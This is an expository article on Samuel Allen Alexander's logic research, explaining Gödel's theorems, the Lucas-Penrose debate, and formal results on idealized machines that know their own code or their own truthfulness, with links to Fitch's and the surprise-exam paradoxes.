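# Samuel Allen Alexander on machines that know their own code, and on measuring them by ordinals

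## The dispute over Gödel's theorems and machine minds

Samuel Allen Alexander is a logician who studies idealized knowing machines and what they can know about themselves. His entry in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2013 doctorate from Ohio State University and gives his fields as logic, epistemology and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. In *A machine that knows its own code*, first published in *Studia Logica* in 2014, Alexander (2018) concludes that a machine can know its own program as long as it does not also know that everything it knows is true.

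The question comes out of an older dispute. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of formal proof, and philosophers have argued since then over whether they show that a human mind cannot be a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* says that such uses of the theorems are more controversial than their uses in logic.

### What Gödel proved

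Both theorems concern formal systems. A formal system has a fixed stock of axioms and fixed rules of inference, and a computer can check whether any given list of formulas is a proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its vocabulary has the symbol 0, the symbol S for "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication. Six axioms fix how these behave:

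- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)
- x · 0 = 0
- x · S(y) = x · y + x

A seventh item, the induction schema, supplies infinitely many axioms. Under these axioms, if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a given number, then it holds of every number. Proving 1 + 1 = 2 in this system takes two steps. The fourth axiom turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the third turns that into SS0.

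Gödel's main device was to give every formula a number. If the symbols 0, S and = have the codes 1, 2 and 3, then the formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 3, 1. Its number is the product of the first three primes raised to those powers, 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factoring 270 recovers the formula. The formula S0 = 0 gets 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7¹ = 10,500. Facts about formulas then become facts about numbers. For example, a formula begins with 0 exactly when its number is divisible by 2 but not by 4. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so proofs get numbers in the same way, and statements of arithmetic can describe proofs in arithmetic.

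Programs are texts too, so they also have numbers. A set of numbers is computably enumerable if some program can list it, meaning that the program, left running forever, eventually prints every member and never prints anything else. W_e is the set that program number e lists. If program 12 printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, W_12 would be the set of even numbers. A program that lists a set may not let us decide whether a given number is in it. For example, a program can list all the programs that eventually halt by running every program side by side and printing each one's number when it stops. But if program 500 has not stopped after a year, we can't infer that it never will. The theorems of Peano arithmetic form a computably enumerable set, since a program can run through all finite lists of formulas, check which are proofs, and print the number of each proof's last line.

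Cheng (2019), in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives the first incompleteness theorem in its modern form. Let F be any extension of Peano arithmetic whose axioms a computer can recognize. Then there is a sentence G that F does not prove if F is consistent, and does not disprove if F is ω-consistent, which is a somewhat stronger condition. F is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

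Given the numbering, the proof of the first half is short. Let B(m, n) mean "m is the number of a proof in F of formula number n". A computer can check this relation, and F proves every true instance of it. Gödel built a sentence G, with number g, of the form ∀x ¬B(x, g), which states that no number is the number of a proof of G. Suppose F proves G. That proof has some number m, so F also proves B(m, g). This contradicts G, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it states that G has no proof in F.

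For the second theorem, Gödel observed that this argument can be carried out in F. F proves the conditional Con(F) → G, where Con(F) is the arithmetical sentence expressing that F is consistent. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

### Lucas and Penrose: the mind goes one better

Gödel's theorems seem to favor minds over machines because we, standing outside a formal system, appear able to capture the truths it misses (Koellner 2018). Lucas (1961) developed this into an argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and a definite number of initial assumptions. If we write each operation as a rule of inference and each assumption as an axiom, whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of the resulting system. If that system is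 consistent and capable of simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true but which a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind, even if it is better at everything else.

Lucas considered the obvious repairs in turn. The mechanist might add the missing sentence as an axiom, but the enlarged machine has its own Gödel sentence. The mechanist might build in a routine that adds such sentences forever, but that routine has a finite specification, and a mind can apply Gödel's method to the whole. Alan Turing had objected that each such triumph is over only one machine, not all machines at once. Lucas answered by describing a game in which the mechanist first produces a definite model of the mind and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. One model without a flaw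 would establish mechanism. Lucas held that he can always find a flaw and that mechanism is therefore false.

The hardest objection Lucas faced was that G is true only if the machine is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem seems to prevent a mind, too, from asserting its own consistency. Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, whereas people reject a contradiction once they notice it and will not assert just anything. Gödel also ruled out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system. A mind can still argue informally from outside it, and Lucas thought it "both proper and reasonable" for a mind to assert its own consistency on that basis.

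The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the case in his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Penrose focuses on how mathematicians come to accept a truth. He argued that if they all relied on one algorithm, it would have to be so complicated or obscure that they could never know it to be valid, since knowing this would let them see that its Gödel sentence is true. Penrose could not believe this, because mathematicians accept a proof when they can reduce it to steps that each of them sees to be correct, and they do not defer to rules that nobody understands. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if the combined argument succeeds, the human mind is not a computer, and no machine could, even in principle, have all of a human's cognitive abilities.

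### Benacerraf: a machine that cannot tell which

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of a 1967 article, first examined the word "prove". An imagined machine called Maud cannot derive its Gödel sentence from its axioms by its rules, but neither can Lucas if he has to use the same axioms and rules. Lucas can argue informally, but nothing in Gödel's theorems stops Maud from following the same reasoning, and Maud too proves that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Benacerraf also doubted Lucas's contest with the mechanist, because it covers only machines that some human mechanist can construct, and those may be a small and simple part of all possible machines.

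He then tried to build the best argument he could on Lucas's behalf. Take everything that follows logically from what a given reasoner can prove, and call it S*. Only truths are provable in the relevant sense, so S* is consistent, and the reasoner, having just gone through this argument, can prove that it is. Now suppose that for some program e:

1. the reasoner can prove that W_e contains basic arithmetic;
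2. the reasoner can prove that everything in W_e belongs to S*;
3. W_e in fact contains everything in S*.

By the second supposition, W_e is provably part of a consistent set, so the reasoner can prove that W_e is consistent. The first supposition lets the reasoner express this in arithmetic as Con(W_e), and by the third, Con(W_e) is in W_e. W_e therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. This is a contradiction, because W_e is part of S*, which is consistent.

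So the three suppositions cannot all hold. Lucas wants to reject the third and conclude that the mind surpasses every machine. Benacerraf pointed out that one could equally reject the first or the second. A reasoner might be a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a program too complex for the reasoner to discover. Lucas cannot write down the Gödel sentence of a machine whose program is hidden from him, and his own mind may be such a machine. Benacerraf concluded that a reasoner who is a Turing machine cannot obey the Socratic command to know thyself.

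Lucas did not accept that this applied to his argument. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) described the argument as "a schema of disproof for any particular version of mechanism", one that starts only when the mechanist makes a specific claim. This is a fair account of how the argument works, but it leaves him with little to say to a mechanist who claims only that we are some machine or other.

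### Gödel's own conclusion

Ten years before Lucas, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture at Brown University (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). He concluded that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication has whole-number solutions. "Absolutely unsolvable" means that no human mind could ever find a proof that settles the problem, in any system. Aldini, Fano and Graziani quote Gödel's conclusion at length in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*.

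Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealized human mind can prove, all of them true. If no program lists K, the mind surpasses every machine. If some program lists K, then by the first incompleteness theorem K omits some true sentence. K also omits that sentence's negation, which is false, so the mind can neither prove nor disprove the sentence. Gödel noted that both halves of the disjunction may be true. He believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but Cheng reports that he admitted to having no convincing argument for this.

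One remark in the lecture bears directly on Alexander's question. Gödel allowed that a finite rule might produce all the axioms that humans find evident. If so, he said, no human could ever know "with mathematical certainty" that the rule yields only correct propositions. We could see that propositions are true one after another, but could trust the rest only on inductive grounds. Not knowing that a program is correct is different from not knowing which program one is, as with Benacerraf's machine, but the two are easy to confuse in the informal debate.

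### Putting "knows" into arithmetic

Gödel's theorems are about formal derivation, while the dispute is about what someone can know, or see to be true. Neither Lucas nor Benacerraf had exact rules for those words, and intuitive rules can lead to contradiction. In an appendix, Benacerraf applied the principle "if I can prove a sentence, it is true" to a sentence, numbered k, which means that I cannot prove sentence k. By the principle, if I can prove sentence k, then I cannot prove it. It follows that I cannot prove it. But this conclusion is sentence k, so I have just proved it, which is a contradiction reached without any assumption about machines.

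Logicians responded by adding a symbol for knowledge to arithmetic and stating its rules. In the 1980s Stewart Shapiro and William Reinhardt independently developed epistemic arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic with an added operator K. Kφ reads "the knower knows φ", where to know means to be able to come to know eventually, given unlimited time. K attaches to the formula φ itself and not to φ's number. The difference matters, because Benacerraf's paradox needs a sentence that refers to its own number and denies that the sentence with that number is provable, and the operator alone gives no means of writing one. Alexander states four axiom schemas, each holding for all formulas φ and ψ and for all values of any free variables:

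| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Kφ, whenever φ is logically valid | The knower knows every truth of pure logic. |
| E2 | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If the knower knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, then it knows ψ. |
| E3 | Kφ → φ | Whatever the knower knows is true. |
| E4 | Kφ → KKφ | If the knower knows something, it knows that it knows it. |

Epistemic arithmetic also requires the knower to know the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas that contain K, and to know each instance of E1 to E4. E3 by itself, Kφ → φ, describes a truthful knower, or a "factive" one in Alexander's terminology. Putting K in front gives K(Kφ → φ), which describes a knower that *knows* it is truthful. A person who was never wrong but had no proof of it could satisfy the first condition without the second.

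### A machine as a list

In this setting, a knowing machine is a knower whose known sentences form a computably enumerable set, and its code is the number e of a program that lists them. Any computer that starts from a computably enumerable set of axioms and draws every logical consequence is a knowing machine.

This is a severe idealization. It ignores nearly everything else about a computer, including its speed, its memory, its senses and the order in which it learns things. It also assumes that the machine never forgets or retracts anything. Benacerraf noted that someone may spend a lifetime proving theorems and end with only seventeen, and that some deductions are too long for anyone to follow, so E2 is already false of people. The idealization also makes "knowing one's own code" a weaker condition than it sounds. Infinitely many programs list the same set, and a machine knows its own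 code if it knows of one such program that it lists exactly what the machine knows. That program need not be the one the machine is actually running.

In return the two kinds of ignorance become exact. Reinhardt expressed "I am a machine and I know which one" by the schema

∃e K∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e),

with one instance for each formula φ that has no free variable other than x. Let φ be "program number x runs forever". The instance then states that there is a particular program e of which the machine knows this much: e lists exactly those programs that the machine knows to run forever. Moving the K to the front gives K∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e), the weaker claim "I know that I am some machine", which fits the reasoner Benacerraf had in mind.

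The stronger schema brings back the problem of self-reference. Membership in W_e is a relation between numbers, so a machine that knows its own code can describe its knowledge in plain arithmetic, which allows self-referring sentences. The formal question is whether a truthful knowing machine can still satisfy Reinhardt's schema for every φ and, if so, which of the axioms E1 to E4 it can know to hold of itself.

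## Whether a truthful machine can know its own code

### Reinhardt's refutation

Reinhardt answered no in 1985. He found an instance of his own schema that contradicts the axioms of epistemic arithmetic, so no knower that satisfies those axioms can know which program lists its knowledge. Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018, first circulated in 2011) gives a shorter proof that makes it easy to see which axiom is responsible for the contradiction.

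Write ⌜φ⌝ for the number of the sentence φ. Suppose that W_e contains the numbers of exactly those sentences the machine knows, and that the machine knows this, so that K(Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e) holds for every sentence φ. Suppose also that the machine is truthful and knows that it is. Gödel's method of building self-referring sentences, now called the diagonal lemma, yields a sentence φ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "program e never prints ⌜φ⌝". We can then reason about the machine as follows:

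1. φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e, by Peano arithmetic.
2. Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, because e is the machine's code.
3. Kφ ↔ ¬φ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Kφ → φ, because the machine is truthful.
5. φ. If φ were false, line 3 would give Kφ, and line 4 would then give φ.

So far there is no contradiction. Lines 3 and 5 together imply that the machine does not know φ, which is just the situation of a formal system and its Gödel sentence. The trouble starts when the machine can go through the same reasoning:

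6. Lines 1, 2 and 4 logically imply φ, and the machine knows this implication, because it knows every truth of pure logic (E1).
7. If the machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4, it therefore knows φ (E2).
8. The machine does know lines 1, 2 and 4. It knows line 1 as a theorem of arithmetic and line 2 because it knows its code. To know line 4 is to satisfy K(Kφ → φ), and this is the one place where the proof uses the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness.
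9. Kφ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, from lines 2 and 9. But lines 1 and 5 give ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e, which is a contradiction.

Line 4 requires only that the machine be truthful, but line 8 requires that it also know it is truthful. This stronger assumption is easy to miss because it usually enters through the order of the axioms. If the list of axioms includes truthfulness and ends with "the machine knows all of the above", then the machine knows that it is truthful. Alexander moved truthfulness after that last item, so the machine is still truthful but does not know that it is.

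*A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) gives a short version of the argument that uses Reinhardt's schema and no diagonal lemma. Substituting the formula x ∉ W_x into the schema and letting x be e gives an equivalence that the machine knows: it knows "e ∉ W_e" if and only if e ∈ W_e. This is line 3 again. If the machine also knows that it is truthful, it can infer both that e ∉ W_e and that it does not know this. It therefore knows "e ∉ W_e", but it also knows that it does not know it, and since what a truthful machine knows is true, this is a contradiction.

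### Knowing that one is some machine

The refutation needs a particular number e in the sentence φ. A machine that knows only that some program lists its knowledge has no such number, and Reinhardt conjectured that this weaker knowledge is compatible with all of epistemic arithmetic. He called this claim, in which K stands at the front of the schema, the strong mechanistic thesis. Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). A truthful machine can therefore know that it is truthful and that it is a machine. It can't work out which machine it is by testing candidate programs because, as Cheng points out, Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm for deciding whether a program lists a given set.

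A machine that knows only its own truthfulness is fairly easy to build. Alexander, simplifying earlier proofs by Shapiro and Carlson, counts a sentence as known if it follows from a suitable set of axioms and is also true, which guarantees truthfulness. Once each axiom is shown to be true, all their consequences are true as well, so the truth requirement excludes nothing and a program can list what the machine knows.

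This shortcut fails once we add the strong mechanistic thesis. To check the thesis, we need to know that the set of known sentences is computably enumerable, but we learn that only after verifying every axiom, including the thesis. If we drop the second condition and count everything that follows from the axioms as known, the circularity arises in Kφ → φ instead. That axiom is true only if all the consequences of the axioms, including itself, are true.

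Carlson avoided the circularity by attaching times to knowledge. He replaced K with a family of operators K^α, each read as "known after time α", where the times α are ordinals, numbers that continue the count 0, 1, 2, ... past every finite number. Whether knowledge at one time is truthful then depends only on axioms about earlier times. He then showed that the times can be removed, because at certain stages further time adds no knowledge about what came before. The proof required deep results about the structure of the ordinals and an induction over the ordinals below ε₀·ω.

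*Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2018) proves a weaker result by elementary means. The proof uses induction only up to ω·ω, the order type of infinitely many copies of the natural numbers laid end to end, but the machine has a weaker theory of its own knowledge. E2 is still true of the machine without restriction, but the machine needs to know only those instances K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) in which K is nested no more deeply in φ than in ψ. The paper drops E4 entirely. Surprisingly, the machine still fully knows its own truthfulness, the axiom for which Carlson needed advanced methods.

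The theorem in *Fast-collapsing theories* is also more general than the conjecture. A set of axioms is generic if, roughly, its axioms stay true of the knower whatever further axioms a program adds. A machine with generic knowledge can learn that it is truthful and remain truthful. "Some program lists my knowledge" is generic, because adding one computable list of axioms to another gives a third. "Program n lists my knowledge" and "whatever I know is true" are not generic. A single new piece of knowledge can make the first false, and adding the axiom 0 = 1 makes the second false. Alexander notes that a machine whose knowledge is generic in a slightly different sense can learn its own code and remain truthful. But once a machine has learned either fact, its knowledge is no longer generic, so the theorem about learning the other no longer applies.

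Alexander later used the same idea to question how logicians state such results. Logicians show that a theory is consistent with some background axioms, and Alexander and Pedersen (2023) observe in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* that the choice of these axioms is sometimes little more than tradition. They propose generic theories for propositional modal logic (which has no quantifiers) as a less arbitrary standard.

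### A machine that knows which machine it is

If knowing one's truthfulness is the only obstacle, a machine without that knowledge should be able to know its code. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander built one. He began with a separate set of axioms Σ(n) for every number n:

- E1, E2 and E4, but not E3;
- the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with the same extended induction as in epistemic arithmetic;
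- ∀x(Kφ ↔ ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ ∈ W_n), for each formula φ with no free variable other than x;
- every logically valid formula, with numerals in place of its free variables;
- Kσ, for every axiom σ in this list, including those that this last item supplies.

The notation ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ stands for a single number that codes a pair, so one program can list everything the machine knows about every formula. The third item amounts to "program n lists my knowledge".

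For most n this is false. Suppose program 12 prints the even numbers. Then Σ(12) contains the claim that the even numbers code the machine's knowledge, but the consequences of Σ(12) form a different set. A program can list that set too, by generating the axioms of Σ(12), deriving their consequences, and printing ⟨k, ⌜φ⌝⟩ whenever it derives that φ holds of the number k. We can write such a program for any n by the same procedure, so there is a computable function f such that program f(n) lists the consequences of Σ(n). Alexander needed an n for which program n and program f(n) list the same set.

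Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees one. For every computable function f that is defined on all numbers, there is an n with W_n = W_{f(n)}. The proof takes four steps:

1. For each number x, let d(x) be the number of this program: run program x on input x, and if the result is a number y, list W_y. The function d is computable, since writing the program down doesn't require running it.
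2. The function that takes x to f(d(x)) is then computable as well. Let v be the number of a program for it.
3. Let n = d(v). By step 1, program n runs program v on input v and then lists the set whose program number comes out.
4. By step 2, that number is f(d(v)), which is f(n). So program n lists W_{f(n)}.

With this n, program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n). Alexander let the machine know φ if and only if φ follows from Σ(n), and checked that each axiom is true of such a machine. E1 holds because the fourth item supplies every valid formula with numerals filled in. E2 holds because a set of consequences is closed under inference. E4 holds because Σ(n) contains Kσ for each of its axioms σ, so E1 and E2 turn any derivation of φ into a derivation of Kφ. The arithmetical axioms are true of the natural numbers. The third item is true by the choice of n, and the last is true because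 every axiom follows from Σ(n).

All the axioms are true, so everything that follows from them is true, and the machine is truthful. E3 holds of the machine even though it is not among the machine's axioms. Because E3 is not an axiom, the check avoids the circularity that arose for Carlson and needs no induction on ordinals. The machine knows its code because its axioms include the third item with K in front.

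The machine knows this one formula at a time. K applies to formulas, and the language cannot quantify over formulas, so the machine has a separate piece of knowledge for each of the infinitely many formulas φ and no single sentence that covers them all. This is still more than Reinhardt's schema requires, because the same n works for every formula, while the schema allows a different e for each.

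### What the machine gives up

Reinhardt's refutation shows that this machine cannot know Kψ → ψ for every sentence ψ, but it leaves open whether many instances are missing or only a few paradoxical ones. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles this. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. He showed that if a suitable formal system proves "if ψ is provable, then ψ", it already proves ψ.

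His derivation carries over to Alexander's machine. It needs three facts. If the machine knows χ, it knows Kχ, because E4 is true of it. It knows every instance of E2, and it knows every instance of E4, because Σ(n) contains both. Let program m print ⌜χ⌝ whenever program n prints the pair ⟨0, ⌜χ⌝⟩ for a sentence χ, so that the machine knows Kχ ↔ ⌜χ⌝ ∈ W_m for each χ. Now suppose that it knows Kψ → ψ for some sentence ψ. Then it knows each of the following:

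1. λ ↔ (⌜λ⌝ ∈ W_m → ψ), for a sentence λ that the diagonal lemma supplies.
2. λ ↔ (Kλ → ψ), from line 1 and its knowledge of its code.
3. K(λ → (Kλ → ψ)), because it knows line 2 and therefore knows that it knows the left-to-right half.
4. Kλ → (KKλ → Kψ), from line 3 by E2, used twice.
5. Kλ → KKλ, by E4.
6. Kλ → Kψ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. Kλ → ψ, from line 6 and the assumption Kψ → ψ.
8. λ, from lines 2 and 7.
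9. Kλ, because it knows line 8.
10. ψ, from lines 7 and 9.

So if the machine knows Kψ → ψ ("if I know ψ, then ψ"), it knows ψ. The converse is trivial, since a machine that knows ψ knows every conditional whose conclusion is ψ. The machine therefore knows Kψ → ψ for exactly those sentences ψ that it knows.

Let ψ be 0 = 1. The machine is truthful, so it does not know that 0 = 1, and by the result just derived it does not know K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 either. Since it knows that 0 ≠ 1, it cannot know ¬K(0 = 1), the statement that it is consistent. This is a stronger limitation than not knowing its own factivity, because a machine could lack a general guarantee of its truthfulness and still know that it never contradicts itself.

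Carlson's machine knows ¬K(0 = 1), along with every other instance of its truthfulness. Löb's derivation fails for it at line 2, where the knower must replace a claim about a particular program with a claim about its own knowledge. Cheng reports a theorem of Reinhardt's that if a knower satisfies epistemic arithmetic and knows that some formula F covers at least everything it knows, then it cannot know that F is consistent. Carlson's machine can therefore know that it is consistent, but it cannot know that a particular description is consistent if it knows that the description covers its knowledge.

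### The exception claimed by Aldini, Fano and Graziani

Aldini and colleagues argue for an exception to the rule that a machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Let f_x(y) be the result of running program x on input y, and let φ(x) be the formula f_x(x) = 1. Putting φ into Reinhardt's schema and taking x = e gives K(Kφ(e) ↔ e ∈ W_e). From this they derive K(Kφ(e) → φ(e)), which is an instance of a machine knowing its own truthfulness. They conclude that a machine that knows which universal machine it is (a universal machine can run any program) also knows, in this self-applied case, that its knowledge is truthful.

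The derivation has a gap. It requires the machine to know that if e ∈ W_e, then f_e(e) = 1, but whether this holds depends on the definition of W_e. *Fast-collapsing theories* defines W_e as the set of outputs of program e. Then e ∈ W_e means that the program returns e on some input, which doesn't determine its result on input e. Cheng uses the other standard definition, the set of inputs on which program e halts. Then e ∈ W_e means that the program halts on input e, but it might return a value other than 1. We can repair this by rewriting the program to return 1 whenever it halts, which leaves W_e unchanged. In their slides, Aldini and colleagues treat e ∈ W_e and φ_e(e) as interchangeable.

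The three authors later adopted a different formula that avoids the problem. If φ(x) is x ∈ W_x, the schema with x = e directly gives K(K(e ∈ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e), and the left-to-right direction is the instance of truthfulness they wanted. This works under either definition of W_e, so the exception is genuine.

Given Löb's theorem, it is unsurprising that Alexander's machine knows that e ∈ W_e. The machine knows "if I know that e ∈ W_e, then e ∈ W_e", and by the theorem it must then know that e ∈ W_e. It also knows the corresponding conditional for 1 + 1 = 2 and for everything else it knows, but not for any sentence it does not know. The only unusual feature is that the machine can learn the conditional for e ∈ W_e before it learns the sentence itself. The conditional comes directly from knowledge of the code, before anyone has run program e to see whether e is in the set, and the sentence then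 follows by Löb's argument. For 1 + 1 = 2, the machine proves the sentence first and the conditional follows trivially. The sentence e ∈ W_e is equivalent to its own knowability, which makes it the kind of sentence Henkin had asked about.

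## What the result means for human minds and for AI systems

### Where Lucas's human gets ahead

Lucas held that a person can see the truth of a Gödel sentence G that a given machine cannot produce. To do so, the person needs both the machine's program e and the premise that the machine is truthful, or at least consistent. Without that premise, the person can prove only the conditional Con(W_e) → G, where W_e is the program's output, and Benacerraf noted that the machine can prove this too. Cheng attributes to Gödel the general point that if we know that everything a machine produces is true, then we know more than the machine produces.

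A second machine could also use this premise. If its axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus Con(W_e), it can derive the conditional, as the first machine does, and then G. If the first machine is consistent, the added axiom is true, and so is everything the second machine proves. Lucas would answer that somebody has to give the second machine its premise, while a person finds it without help. His argument therefore depends on how people come to know that a machine is consistent.

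They would need a remarkable power to know this about every consistent machine. Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, observes that anyone who could always tell whether a formal theory is consistent could settle every claim that all numbers have some property a computer can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If such a claim is false, even a very weak theory of arithmetic can verify a counterexample by calculation. Adding the claim to the weak theory therefore produces a contradiction exactly when the claim is false. A person who could tell whether the enlarged theory is consistent could tell whether the claim is true. There is no reason to think that people can do this in general.

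Lucas relied on informal arguments for consistency, made from outside the system. Raatikainen replies that if these arguments are less certain than proofs, a mechanist can accept them. If they are as certain as proofs but impossible to formalize, people must use axioms that no formal system could contain. That claim is much stronger than Gödel's theorems support, so it needs its own argument.

### Do mathematicians know that their methods are sound?

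A better reply for the anti-mechanist is that the argument needs only one machine, the one that supposedly matches the mathematician's own mind, and the mathematician seems to be in a special position to judge that machine. Mathematicians accept a method of proof because they see that it is sound, and nobody can know a falsehood. So if program e lists exactly what a mathematician can prove, the mathematician should be able to tell that W_e is consistent. Alexander takes this reply seriously. In *An Axiomatic Version of Fitch’s Paradox* (2013) he writes that the idealized knowledge of mankind is surely truthful, and that we know this or at least presuppose it. It is reasonable to say of somebody else, "He is truthful and doesn't know it", but "we are truthful and we don't know it" sounds paradoxical.

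One answer is to grant that mathematicians know that whatever they can prove is true, but point out that they can apply this to program e only if they also know that e lists what they can prove. Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful but not which program it is, so it never gets beyond its own program. Raatikainen concedes that Gödel's theorems refute a mechanist who names a particular theory and claims that we know, with mathematical certainty, both that it matches our minds and that it is consistent. But mechanists need not claim this. For example, someone who identified the program by studying the brain would have only empirical evidence for the match, so anything they inferred from it about W_e would not be a mathematical proof.

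Another answer is to doubt the premise. "Accepted methods" covers theories that mathematicians trust to very different degrees. Raatikainen's examples run from weak arithmetic, which hardly anyone doubts, through set theory to axioms asserting that ever larger infinite sets exist. For some of these, the main evidence of consistency may be that nobody has yet derived a contradiction. Alexander adds, as a last resort, that errors sometimes spread widely among mathematicians before someone corrects them. He suggests counting something as "limit knowledge" only if, from some point on, it is always both known and true. If new errors keep appearing, "everything we now accept is true" never becomes permanently true, so it is not limit knowledge. The answer that grants the premise is easier to defend, since it does not require doubting ordinary arithmetic.

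Penrose later tried to argue without assuming that we know which program we are. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he imagined a mathematician who supposes "I am F". The mathematician's methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound, and so is F with the added statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of this enlarged system must then be true. But the mathematician reached that conclusion using only what the enlarged system contains, so the system should be able to reach it too, which is impossible. The argument assumes knowledge of one's own truthfulness in the step from "my methods are sound" to "F is sound".

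The argument uses a notion of truth that applies to statements that mention truth, and logicians disagree about which theory of it is right. Cheng reports that Koellner formalized the argument in one such theory and found that it fails there. The same theory can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind is a machine. A different theory of truth might lead to a different result, but nobody has yet turned Lucas's or Penrose's argument into a proof that minds are not machines.

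In 1951 Gödel remarked that no human could be mathematically certain of a rule that produces every axiom humans find evident. This anticipates part of Alexander's trade-off, because his machine knows its rule but cannot prove even that the rule never leads to a contradiction. According to Raatikainen, Gödel also considered the possibility that people could discover which theory matches their minds, but only with empirical certainty. Alexander's machine, by contrast, knows its code as securely as it knows that 1 + 1 = 2.

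In the 2013 paper, Alexander says that his reasoning applies mainly to specific, formal knowers. He does not claim that people are machines or that they are ignorant of their own truthfulness. Other writers often draw a broader conclusion from Reinhardt's refutation. Cheng, for instance, concludes that we could know that we are a Turing machine but could not know which one. This follows from Cheng's axioms, which include K(Kφ → φ), but Alexander's theorem shows that it does not follow without that axiom. The theorem is not evidence for mechanism, since it shows only that a machine can have one kind of self-knowledge.

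### Paradoxes that use the same premise

Alexander has argued that K(Kφ → φ) also causes problems in two well-known paradoxes that have nothing to do with machines. If he is right, this is an independent reason to doubt the principle.

Fitch's paradox starts from the view that every truth could be known. Suppose that φ is true but nobody knows it. Then "φ is true and nobody knows it" is a truth, so somebody could know it. But anyone who knew it would know φ, which would make it false that nobody knows φ. So the view implies that there are no unknown truths, which is absurd.

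Alexander replaced the usual rules of inference with separate axioms to see what each contributes. The knower's truthfulness alone implies ¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), which says that the knower does not know that φ is an unknown truth. The paradox also requires that the knower *could not* know that φ is an unknown truth. In Alexander's system, something is impossible if the knower knows it to be false, so the knower must know ¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ). To know that, it must know K¬Kφ → ¬Kφ, which is an instance of its own truthfulness. Alexander dropped the assumption that the knower knows this and built a model in which the remaining axioms hold and some truth is unknown. In the model every sentence is knowable, even the false ones, and he admits he may have gone too far.

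*On a New Tentative Solution to Fitch's Paradox* (2016) raises a more serious objection. Standard theories of necessity treat everything provable as necessary. Since ¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ) is provable from truthfulness alone, these theories make it necessary, and the paradox returns whether or not the knower knows that it is truthful. Alexander had also pointed out that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. The paper answers that a person is not tied to one theory and can prove this soundness in a stronger one. Truthfulness may not be essential to the puzzle. San, in *Fitch's Paradox and Level-Bridging Principles*, derives Fitch's conclusion from weaker assumptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* notes that related paradoxes arise for rational belief, which can be false. Fitch's paradox therefore gives little reason to give up K(Kφ → φ).

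The surprise examination is a better example. A teacher announces a surprise exam for next week. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday night they would know it was coming. With Friday excluded, the same reasoning excludes Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there can be no exam, and are surprised when the teacher gives one.

Aldini, Alexander and Graziani (2022), in *Knowledge-of-own-factivity*, trace the surprise exam paradox to the definition of surprise. Under the usual definition, students are surprised if the exam comes on a day when they did not know it would. But they would also be surprised if they "knew" that the exam was on Friday and it came on Thursday. Truthful students, who "know" only true things, can never be in that situation, so an outside observer can leave it out of the definition, but the students can do so only if they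 know that they are truthful.

With the fuller definition, the students can still exclude Friday, because no later day remains. But to exclude Thursday, they must rule out that by Wednesday night they will wrongly "know" that the exam is on Friday. The three authors prove that the contradiction remains if the students know their own truthfulness at all times. For any week of at least three days, it disappears if each day they know only that their knowledge on earlier days was truthful.

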